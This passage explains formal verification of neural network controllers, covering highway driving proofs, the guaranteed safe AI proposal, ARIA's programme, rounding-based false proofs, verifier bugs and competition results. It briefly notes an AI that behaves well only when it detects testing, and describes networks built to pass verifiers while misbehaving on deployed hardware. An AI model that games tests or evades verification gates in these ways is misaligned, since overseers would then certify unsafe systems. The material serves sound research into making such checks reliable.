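Engineers usually guard against errors in the model f by loosening it. For example, they let the brakes deliver anything between 4 and 6 m/s² instead of exactly 5. The proof then holds for every value in that range, and it is much easier to defend the claim that the range contains the true value. But a looser model allows more bad runs, so fewer safe policies pass.

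Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the doubt that remains. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The cruise controller's proof covers 50 steps, so if the probability of a model error at each step is ε = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of safety is 95 per cent. An hour of driving at ten decisions per second takes 36,000 steps, and the same ε gives a bound of practically zero. To reach 99 per cent for the hour, ε would have to be below about one in 3.6 million. The bound is pessimistic, because most model errors don't cause a crash. ε has to be estimated from measurements of the real system, so the safety guarantee still depends partly on statistical evidence, even though the theorem can be proved without it.

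The car can also leave the operating domain. For a proof with a time limit, this normally happens as soon as the time is up. An invariant rules out leaving in the model, so if the real car leaves, either it started outside or the model was wrong.

Engineers can add a monitor that checks whether the assumptions still hold while the controller is running, and a backup controller that takes over when they don't. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a smaller core specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

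### The ABZ 2025 highway study

The formal methods conference ABZ set a case study for 2025 in which a neural network drives a car on a highway and must avoid nearby cars. The case study came with a written specification and a simulator, highway-env, for training the network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses the single-lane version using VerSAILLE's envelope method.

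Their model has two cars of length L, and is loose wherever a real road would be unpredictable. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The car with the network, called the ego car, decides at least once every T seconds but not at regular intervals. Its brakes deliver at least b, while the other car may brake at up to B, which can be harder. When the ego car is behind, it must always be able to stop in time:

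x_ego + v_ego²/(2b) + L < x_front + v_front²/(2B)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 4 m/s² and B = 6 m/s². The ego car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the car in front needs 75, so the gap between them must exceed 37.5 metres. The gap must be larger by T · v_ego if the ego car is to hold its speed until the next decision.

Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that any controller that keeps to this envelope avoids a collision indefinitely, if the ego car starts with enough room to brake. They also proved the case where the ego car is in front and escapes by accelerating. Each theorem involves only one other car, so neither covers an ego car with one neighbour braking ahead and another closing in behind, where the need to brake conflicts with the need to accelerate.

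The VerSAILLE argument extends the unlimited guarantee to any network that stays within the envelope. A verifier called NCubeV checks whether a particular network does so.

Prebet and colleagues found the first fault before running the case study. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. For the agents supplied with the case study, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple control loop then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would "brake" to a target of 15 m/s and therefore speed up. The theorems did not apply to such an agent, so they changed the simulator's settings and trained a network that could brake, coast or accelerate directly.

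That network failed, and NCubeV listed 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. A car can leave the envelope without crashing, so simulations were run from representative states in these regions. There were 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, all of which the network could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

Prebet and colleagues trace much of this to the training environment. The simulator moves other cars according to the Intelligent Driver Model, which was devised to study congestion and rarely produces emergency stops. The ego car always had full braking power in training, although the specification allows for less. They also suspect that the simulator draws its starting states from a small part of the permitted range. In 1,000 new runs with weak brakes and a front car that made an emergency stop, the car controlled by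 the network crashed 996 times. With either of two run-time filters derived from the proved envelope, it never crashed.

For a second network, they placed 80 per cent of the starting states in training inside the invariant and gave other cars a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons and assumed full braking power. This network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, but it failed the proof. NCubeV found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations based on them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car and 4,852 in ordinary traffic. The counts for the two networks are not comparable, because the second check allowed for up to five cars.

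In 181 of these crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the ego car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which seemed to contradict the theorem. The cause was the simulator's use of the Euler method, which moves a car through each time step at the speed it had at the start of the step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. With ten steps per second, the error in a stop from 30 m/s is 1.5 metres, and with 100 steps it is 15 centimetres. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

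The simulator also produced occasional speeds outside the model's range. One of the filters acts only in states that the proof covers, so it would have switched off at those speeds, and the researchers had to adjust its speed limits to keep it working. Throughout the study, they treated their model as right and the simulator as wrong. The written specification supported this choice, but they acknowledge that other projects may have no such document.

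### Guaranteed safe AI

Highway driving suits formal proof because tyres and brakes limit what other drivers can do. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want similar guarantees for advanced AI. They argue that testing will never be enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

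The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal has three components that match the parts of a proof gate. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

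Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, level 0 is having no model, level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Specifications go up to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. The cruise controller's hand-written rule belongs at level 3. Verifiers go up to level 10, and a sound proof of the kind available for small controllers is at level 9. Verifiers are therefore much further along their scale than specifications are along theirs.

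It is hard to specify formally that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An engineer could substitute something measurable, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm in normal situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. They see more promise in specifications for whole systems. For example, an engineer can define a collision mathematically, even if nobody can define what it means for a camera system to recognise every object correctly.

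The world model has drawn the strongest criticism. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The objection, which Dickson's essay represents, is that nobody can write an adequate model of people, biology or society, so a proof based on a model of them would reveal little about what will really happen.

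Dickson also says most supporters believe that proofs can effectively guarantee a failure rate of 0 per cent. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now science and technology lead of a British programme on the subject, answers that the specification may involve probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. That corrects an overstatement, but a proved limit on the probability of harm depends on the world model as much as a proof that the failure rate is zero would.

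Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people the way Prebet and colleagues modelled the other car. The model is a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of them. A commenter on the same defence asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The set has to be complete but small enough to be useful. If it includes every conceivable reaction, the gate refuses almost every message, because some reaction to it would be harmful. If it leaves some reactions out, the proof rests on the psychological claim that they never occur. Physics limits what a car can do, but nobody has an equivalent set of limits for minds.

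Biology raises a similar problem, which Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that one can't deduce from physical laws. Those facts would have to come from data, with cautious allowance for uncertainty.

They have three replies to the general claim that the world is too complex to model:

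1. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one.
2. An AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible.
3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The reply about uncertainty works only if someone can estimate the uncertainty, which is hard in situations that have never occurred. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because a model can be good enough for planning and far too crude for a safety proof. A planner needs to find only one course of action that works, whereas a safety proof has to bound the results of every course the system might take. The point about explicit assumptions is right, although an explicit assumption can still be false.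 The highway study supports the point, since the written model allowed Prebet and colleagues to find the simulator's faults.

A soundness guarantee is conditional on premises that the proof takes for granted, and a run-time monitor checks those premises. Another commenter on that defence overlooks this in arguing that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The same commenter calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound over-approximations are feasible.

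Critics and supporters disagree less about narrower uses. One participant in the same discussion considers much of the plan premature but thinks AI could help secure software. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, nobody has to model the human body, though the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

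### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The original plan was to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which are in effect proof gates for AI systems.

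Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round, which included work on pharmaceutical supply chains, was to finish as scheduled.

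In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan she published in May as the new director, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, a call for further teams is open until 31 October 2026 and offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

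ARIA's stated reasons for its new focus are the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not the objection that the world is too complex to model. The new focus still avoids much of that objection, because people designed programming languages and processors and can write down how these are meant to behave. It also has a precedent in a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, where formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter.

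Even for software, the model can leave out something that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Part of the programme is therefore devoted to tools that help people check them by identifying edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

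## False acceptance: how unsafe policies can pass

Even if the specification, the physics model and the operating domain are all correct, a verifier can still report that a policy is proved safe when it is unsafe on the car's computer. One cause is that the proof applies to a network that calculates exactly, while the car's computer rounds. The other is a bug in the verifier, in which case there may be no valid proof.

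### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision (32 bits) keeps about 7 decimal digits and double precision (64 bits) about 16. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get either 1 or 0 when it adds 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 100 and −100. If it adds them from left to right, the running total is 0.4, 0.8, 1, 101 and 1, with no rounding. If it starts with 100 and adds −100 last, it rounds 100.4 to 100, loses the other small numbers in the same way, and ends at 0.

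Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once (the batch size), and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues therefore write the deployed network as r(x; E), the set of all outputs that can occur for input x in the environment E. Verifiers aim to prove this about the exact network f:

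f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the box

The user needs a different statement:

z ≥ 0 for every x in the box and every z in r(x; E)

How much the difference matters depends on how the network's output is used. The cruise controller outputs an acceleration, and an error in the sixth digit is harmless unless the proof had almost no margin. A collision-avoidance network scores several possible advisories and issues the one with the best score. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the advice completely.

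### Turning rounding errors into false proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately produced such failures in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Other researchers had already noticed that verifiers occasionally gave wrong results, but by Jia and Rinard's account, nobody had systematically tried to disprove a verifier's claims in this way.

Researchers tested MIPVerify, a supposedly complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver, on image classifiers trained to resist small changes. The property to be proved was that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove this, then found the nearby image that came closest to getting another label. They randomly changed its pixels by at most two parts in ten million until rounding errors changed the label, which produced an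 image that the proof had ruled out. They did this for several ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a widely used library. Each rounds differently, so each needed its own images.

In these cases the network was fixed and only the input was adversarial, so the failures lie extremely close to the point where the property stops being true. A proof with a slightly larger margin would exclude them. Jia and Rinard also consider an attacker who supplies the network, for example to a user who runs a verifier to decide whether to accept it, as a proof gate does. They show that such an attacker can exploit rounding inside CROWN itself to get a wrong result.

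### Networks that react to where they run

Some verifiers use outward rounding to guard against their own rounding errors. They round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval can still miss the deployed network's output. The interval contains that output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the network. But if the network may add in any order, then for some inputs and some orders used by the verifier, the interval misses an output the network can produce.

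In the three-digit example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first gets an interval from 1 to 1, with nothing to round outward, but the deployed computer may add in a different order and return 0. The proof by Szász and colleagues needs only a sum of constants, so it applies to every network that contains sums. CROWN's lines and zonotopes offer no extra protection in this simple case, because both reduce to forms of interval arithmetic. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't help either, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which means a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

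Szász and colleagues then tested verifiers on networks built to exploit the gap. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and hid in each copy a component that responds to the computing environment, so that the copy labels 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in one environment and 0.11 per cent in another. Some copies react to numerical precision, and three react to the order of additions. The researchers ran those three in eight environments, combining two libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of the three had the higher accuracy when it processed the digits in batches of ten and the lower accuracy when it processed the same digits one at a time.

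Eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, then tried to prove robustness for the first 100 test images. Because the hidden behaviour affects almost every image, a set-up passed only if it proved none of the 100 robust.

| What the copy reacts to | Environments in which it failed | Set-ups that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the precision chosen as its trigger | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
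| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is more worrying because the failure really occurs. However, each set-up was tested on a copy that fails at the precision the verifier was not using, so the test doesn't show that a verifier matched to the deployment would miss it. The hardest copy never failed in any environment tried. The verifiers' ten misses on it count against them only if they must cover every possible order, as Szász and colleagues think they should. They attribute the four successes on the harder copy to luck.

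Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a component like this by accident, so the result matters most for a gate that receives networks from people who may want to get an unsafe one accepted. Running the deployed network on its own hardware would expose these particular copies immediately if that hardware triggers them, because they would then get nearly everything wrong. A network that misbehaved on only a few inputs could still pass such a test.

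### Bugs in the verifiers

Programming errors in a verifier can produce false proofs without an attacker, and they are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult problem. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be an advance or a mistake. In the 2023 network verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set on vision transformers, and the organisers later found the results unsound.

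In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems whose answers they knew. Each problem asks whether a small classifier gives the same label throughout a box of inputs. They trained the network to mislabel a chosen point near the edge of the box by a small margin, while correctly labelling any other point that an automated attack could find in the box. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 networks. In two networks that they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs labelled correctly by the network. They also included ordinary problems with no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every problem had a counterexample.

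Any "proved" on a problem with a planted counterexample is a false acceptance. Three of the verifiers tested made this mistake:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly proved properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image by its average. Both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which silently assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix.
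- The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly proved 29 properties, 19 of them on vision transformers and 10 on a network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version made no such error, though it no longer supports vision transformers.

When set to split at neurons, α,β-CROWN accepted 10 of the 206 planted problems, or 5 per cent. All 10 were among the 20 problems with average pooling, so it accepted half of those and none of the others. An engineer whose controllers used average pooling would therefore have had a far less reliable gate than the overall rate suggests.

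### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if more than 93.75 per cent of guesses are right.

Judging an answer wrong requires a valid counterexample, and rounding complicates that too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. A property can hold for the original box but fail for a slightly larger one, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the original box, and the organisers check the output by running the network on it with a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that answered "proved".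 Under that rule, the organisers could accept contradictory answers on adaptive cruise control. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so verdicts on borderline cases depend on the software.

In the main track, the organisers recorded 955 wrong answers from a tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox and 1 each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. On the four sets that concern control, the tools other than Agate gave 5 wrong answers and almost 2,900 right ones in total.

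These numbers include both false proofs and "violated" answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, which would make a gate refuse a policy, not accept it. Agate's developer attributes part of his tool's total to a last-minute bug that broke its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made its only error on a set built on the SoundnessBench idea, and NeuralSAT made eight on the same set.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when a property happens to be true, a tool that has proved nothing gets the same credit as a tool with a proof. SobolBox, for example, searches for extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none of those it finds breaks it. This is not a proof, and its developer calls the results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited 204 of them as correct. In a set on image generation, SobolBox got credit for one more "proved" result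 than the two highest-ranked tools.

The vision transformer results raise the same doubt as in 2023. ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so the results could not show whether any of ACT's proofs were wrong. Ladner and colleagues do not call its answers wrong, and its method may suit these networks.

### Remedies and their limits

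For a car, the most direct remedy for rounding is to keep the computing environment constant. The manufacturer chooses the processor and the software, and can make the network process one input at a time, at one precision and with one order of operations. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order and rounding rules. The verifier then has to reproduce every relevant detail of the car's computer, and a software update can invalidate the proof. A service that runs one network on many kinds of hardware can't easily keep its environment constant.

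Guarantees of floating-point soundness differ between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of PyRAT that claims floating-point soundness without qualification. The 2026 description limits the claim to ordinary processors, excluding graphics processors.

Another option is to leave room for every possible order. If a computer adds n numbers and rounds to the nearest storable number each time, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the total error to

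(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

whatever the order, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 20 numbers no larger than 1, this is about 0.00002. (Rounding in the multiplications adds a little more.) A verifier can widen each sum by this amount and carry the wider bounds through the network. A normal controller would lose little. For a network in which very large numbers cancel out, the bounds would be too wide to prove anything, so the gate would refuse it. The formula doesn't apply to libraries that replace the sum with a different calculation, such as the Winograd method for image networks, which Jia and Rinard note is faster but has larger rounding errors.

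In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The computer stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, and whole numbers add up exactly as long as they fit in memory. With a unit of 0.1, the earlier sum becomes 4 + 4 + 2 + 1000 − 1000, which is 10 units in any order. Multiplication still needs rounding, but by a known amount. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network. The verifier must analyse the fixed-point network itself, including whether a number could grow too large to store. Converting a trained controller to a coarse unit may also make it drive worse.

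None of this protects against bugs in the verifier. To catch those, the verifier can log its proof for a second, much smaller program to check. In the earlier two-neuron example, where the claim was y ≤ 1.5, the log would contain the two straight lines and the instruction to add them. The checker uses exact fractions to confirm that each line lies above its ReLU and that the sum gives y ≤ 1. For branch and bound, it also confirms that the parts cover the whole box. The checker never has to search for a proof, so it can be simple enough to verify formally.

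A checked log still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, so the rounding problem remains. The checker also has to interpret the network file correctly. A checker that made the same assumption about average pooling as auto_LiRPA would have confirmed the false proofs. Support for proof production is also limited. Zhou and colleagues object that it is tied to particular verifiers and can't be used to test most of the others, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

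A gate could instead require two verifiers to agree. This works only if they fail independently, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because they shared a library. SuperSimple uses the same library, and several other tools call Gurobi. Shared assumptions also make verifiers fail together, as in the Szász tests, where all ten set-ups missed the same two kinds of network. Requiring agreement also raises the false rejection rate, because the gate refuses every policy that only one of the tools can prove safe. If it had required PyRAT to agree with α,β-CROWN on the drone controller in the 2026 competition, it would have rejected all 68 true stability properties.

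### What a false acceptance rate can be based on

A soundness theorem implies a false acceptance rate of zero for the mathematical model, but it doesn't give a rate for the installed system. Competition results don't give one either, because the rate is the share of unsafe candidates that the gate accepts, and nobody knows which candidates are unsafe for properties that no tool has settled.

Planted failures provide the right denominator for a false acceptance rate, which is the number of candidates known to be unsafe. If a gate accepts none of n independently chosen unsafe candidates, its false acceptance rate for candidates of that kind is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. PyRAT accepted none of the 186 planted problems it supported in SoundnessBench, which would put its rate below about 1.6 per cent if the problems were independent. They are not, because they come from only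 24 networks and a bug usually affects every network with a certain feature. PyRAT also found none of the counterexamples. It avoided false acceptance by failing to reach a verdict, and a gate that refused every candidate would avoid it too.

The most relevant evidence about a particular gate would come from planting failures in controllers of the same design as the real candidates. Engineers would have to send these controllers through the whole process, from file conversion to the final hardware, because an error can enter at any stage. The resulting estimate of the false acceptance rate would cover accidental errors similar to the planted ones, but not attacks, since an attacker needs to find only one unsafe network that the gate wrongly accepts and can then submit it every time.

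## False rejection: why safe policies go unproved

A proof gate refuses a safe policy whenever its verifier fails to find a proof, and even good verifiers fail on small problems. In the 2026 competition for closed-loop verification tools, CORA returned "unknown" for a network that controls a double pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of another rod. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved that the same network meets its specification. If their proofs are correct, a gate that relied on CORA would have refused a safe controller.

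### What four tools could prove in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Some benchmarks come in several versions, which makes 23 problems in total. A dash in the table means the tool reported no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
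|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring (TORA), stay in bounds | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | – | proved, 66 s |
| TORA, reach a goal, tanh network | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.9 s | proved, 0.04 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| TORA, reach a goal, sigmoid network | proved, 4.7 s | proved, 7.1 s | proved, 0.04 s | proved, 0.1 s |
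| Unicycle, reach a goal | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | – | proved, 7.1 s |
| Climb advice for pilots (VerticalCAS), 8 versions | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.3 s each | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.4 s each | – | 2 proved, 2 violated, under 0.03 s each |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated, 0.03 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | unknown, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | – | proved, 825 s |
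| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | violated, 5.6 s | violated, 1.2 s | – | violated, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | – | violated, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | unclear, 0.9 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | – | – | unknown, 7.5 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
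| Navigation, trained for robustness | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | – | – |

Sasaki and colleagues list a violation for immrax on attitude control in their results table, but write in the text that immrax verified the benchmark. CROWN-Reach's CartPole entry is presumably the one they list as "Balancing". The "more robust" pendulum network has a specification with tighter limits, so it fails although the "less robust" one passes.

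The table contains three demonstrated false rejections: CORA on the double pendulum, and JuliaReach on the quadrotor and the ordinary navigation controller. In each case two other tools found a proof. Nobody has proved or refuted the docking specification, or the CartPole specification over its full starting range.

These gaps have persisted. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks and had one more tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 gave essentially the same verdicts, although JuliaReach was much faster.

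Gaps like these have five main causes, which often act together.

### Limits of principle

Two theorems suggest that verification is hopeless in general, and both are easy to over-read.

Deciding whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network break a given property is NP-complete, a result that Sasaki and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and others. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. But a method that always decided quickly whether a counterexample exists could also be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

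The theorem is about the worst case. It implies that some safe networks will probably exceed any practical time limit, but not that any particular controller is hard to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 338 control problems in the network competition. Given enough time, a complete verifier can prove any true property of a ReLU network. However, a proof gate requires evidence that the property holds, which can be much longer than evidence of a violation. A single input is enough to show a violation, but as far as anyone knows, a true property may have no short proof.

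The theorem about closed loops is stronger. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with switches between modes, like a car that changes gear. Whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system, even with unlimited time.

Every sound verifier for general hybrid systems leaves some safe systems unproved, however long it runs, because a hybrid system can imitate a computer program. Two counters are enough to run any program, and a continuous variable can store a count n as the number 2⁻ⁿ. Halving the variable adds one to the count, doubling it subtracts one, and comparing it with 1 tests whether the count is zero. Each line of the program becomes a mode. If the engineer labels the program's final line "unsafe", the system is safe exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm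 can decide for all programs whether they run forever.

The cruise controller is not such a system, because the imitation needs unlimited time and infinitely precise numbers, while the controller's specification covers 5 seconds and holds with some margin. If the physics and the network respond continuously, a verifier can in principle split the starting states into smaller and smaller boxes until its overestimates fit within that margin. The obstacle is then the number of boxes, since halving each of the cruise controller's four starting ranges multiplies it by 16.

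Neither theorem explains why CORA failed on a double pendulum that two other tools could handle, so its bounds must have been too loose.

### Errors that accumulate from step to step

A verifier that follows the closed loop step by step encloses the reachable set in a shape at each step and starts the next step from that shape, so any unreachable states inside it carry over. In the basic version, which Li and colleagues describe, the shape is an axis-aligned box.

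Suppose that the allowed states form a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and that the closed loop turns every state by 45 degrees around the centre at each step. After one step the true set is a square standing on one corner, with its corners at a distance of √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around it reaches from −√2 to √2 in both directions. At the next step the verifier turns this larger box and encloses it again, so the box grows by another factor of √2. After k steps its side is

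2 · (√2)ᵏ

After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area. The true set never grows, and because ten turns of 45 degrees make one and a quarter full turns, the true set lies exactly where it began after the tenth step. If the unsafe states began 2 units from the centre, the system would be safe forever, but the verifier could not prove it safe beyond the second step.

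The same effect can make a converging system look unstable. If each step also shrinks all distances by 20 per cent, then after ten steps the true set is about a tenth of its original width, while the box is 3.4 times its original width.

CORA's docking result has this appearance. The simulated runs look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the reachable set "explodes over time". In this benchmark a spacecraft approaches another one, and for 40 seconds its speed must not exceed a limit that falls with the distance:

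speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

They attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule. The starting states also leave little room for error. At the nearest corner of the starting box, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest allowed start is 0.396 m/s, so overestimating the speed by 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach could prove the specification after its developers halved both velocity ranges, which lowers the fastest start to 0.198 m/s.

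Zonotopes can be rotated without error, so the square causes no error in CORA or JuliaReach. But every ReLU whose sign is uncertain adds a factor to the zonotope at every step, so a network with 100 such neurons would add 5,000 factors in 50 steps. To keep the computation manageable, tools occasionally merge small factors into a box, which reintroduces the same kind of error.

More frequent control can make the problem worse. When the square turns by an angle θ at each step, the box grows by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. A full turn in 8 steps of 45 degrees enlarges it 16-fold, but a full turn in 80 steps of 4.5 degrees enlarges it about 335-fold. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, observed a similar effect for an aircraft that a network steers along a runway using a camera. They divided the aircraft's possible positions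 and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the share from which the analysis could guarantee that it stays on the runway:

| Control decisions per second | Share of cells verified as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

A controller that reacts more often usually controls better, so the aircraft itself probably didn't become unsafe. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues modelled control as continuous, using a method that doesn't step through each decision, the share was 84 per cent.

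The same effect probably occurs in CartPole. Its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the 10-second specification takes 500 steps, compared with the cruise controller's 50. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds looser. CORA's developers obtained a proof only after cutting each starting range to 40 per cent of its width. There are four ranges, so the proof covers 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, of the original box's volume.

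A verifier can avoid some of this by treating several steps as one formula and enclosing only the final result. If it combined the ten turns of the square before drawing a box, it would get the original square back. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, do this for whole trajectories and note that it takes more computation than verifying single steps. They write that the bounds still become very loose as networks grow, which limits such analyses to controllers with a few hundred neurons. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, also wrote that methods fast enough to run while the system operates gave bounds too loose to verify useful properties, while tighter methods were too slow.

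### The convex relaxation barrier

Bounds also become loose inside the network, within a single step. For a neuron whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tightest convex region around the ReLU's graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and solvers can find the extremes of such regions efficiently.) CROWN bounds each neuron's output from below with only one line, so using the full triangle for every neuron might allow much more to be proved.

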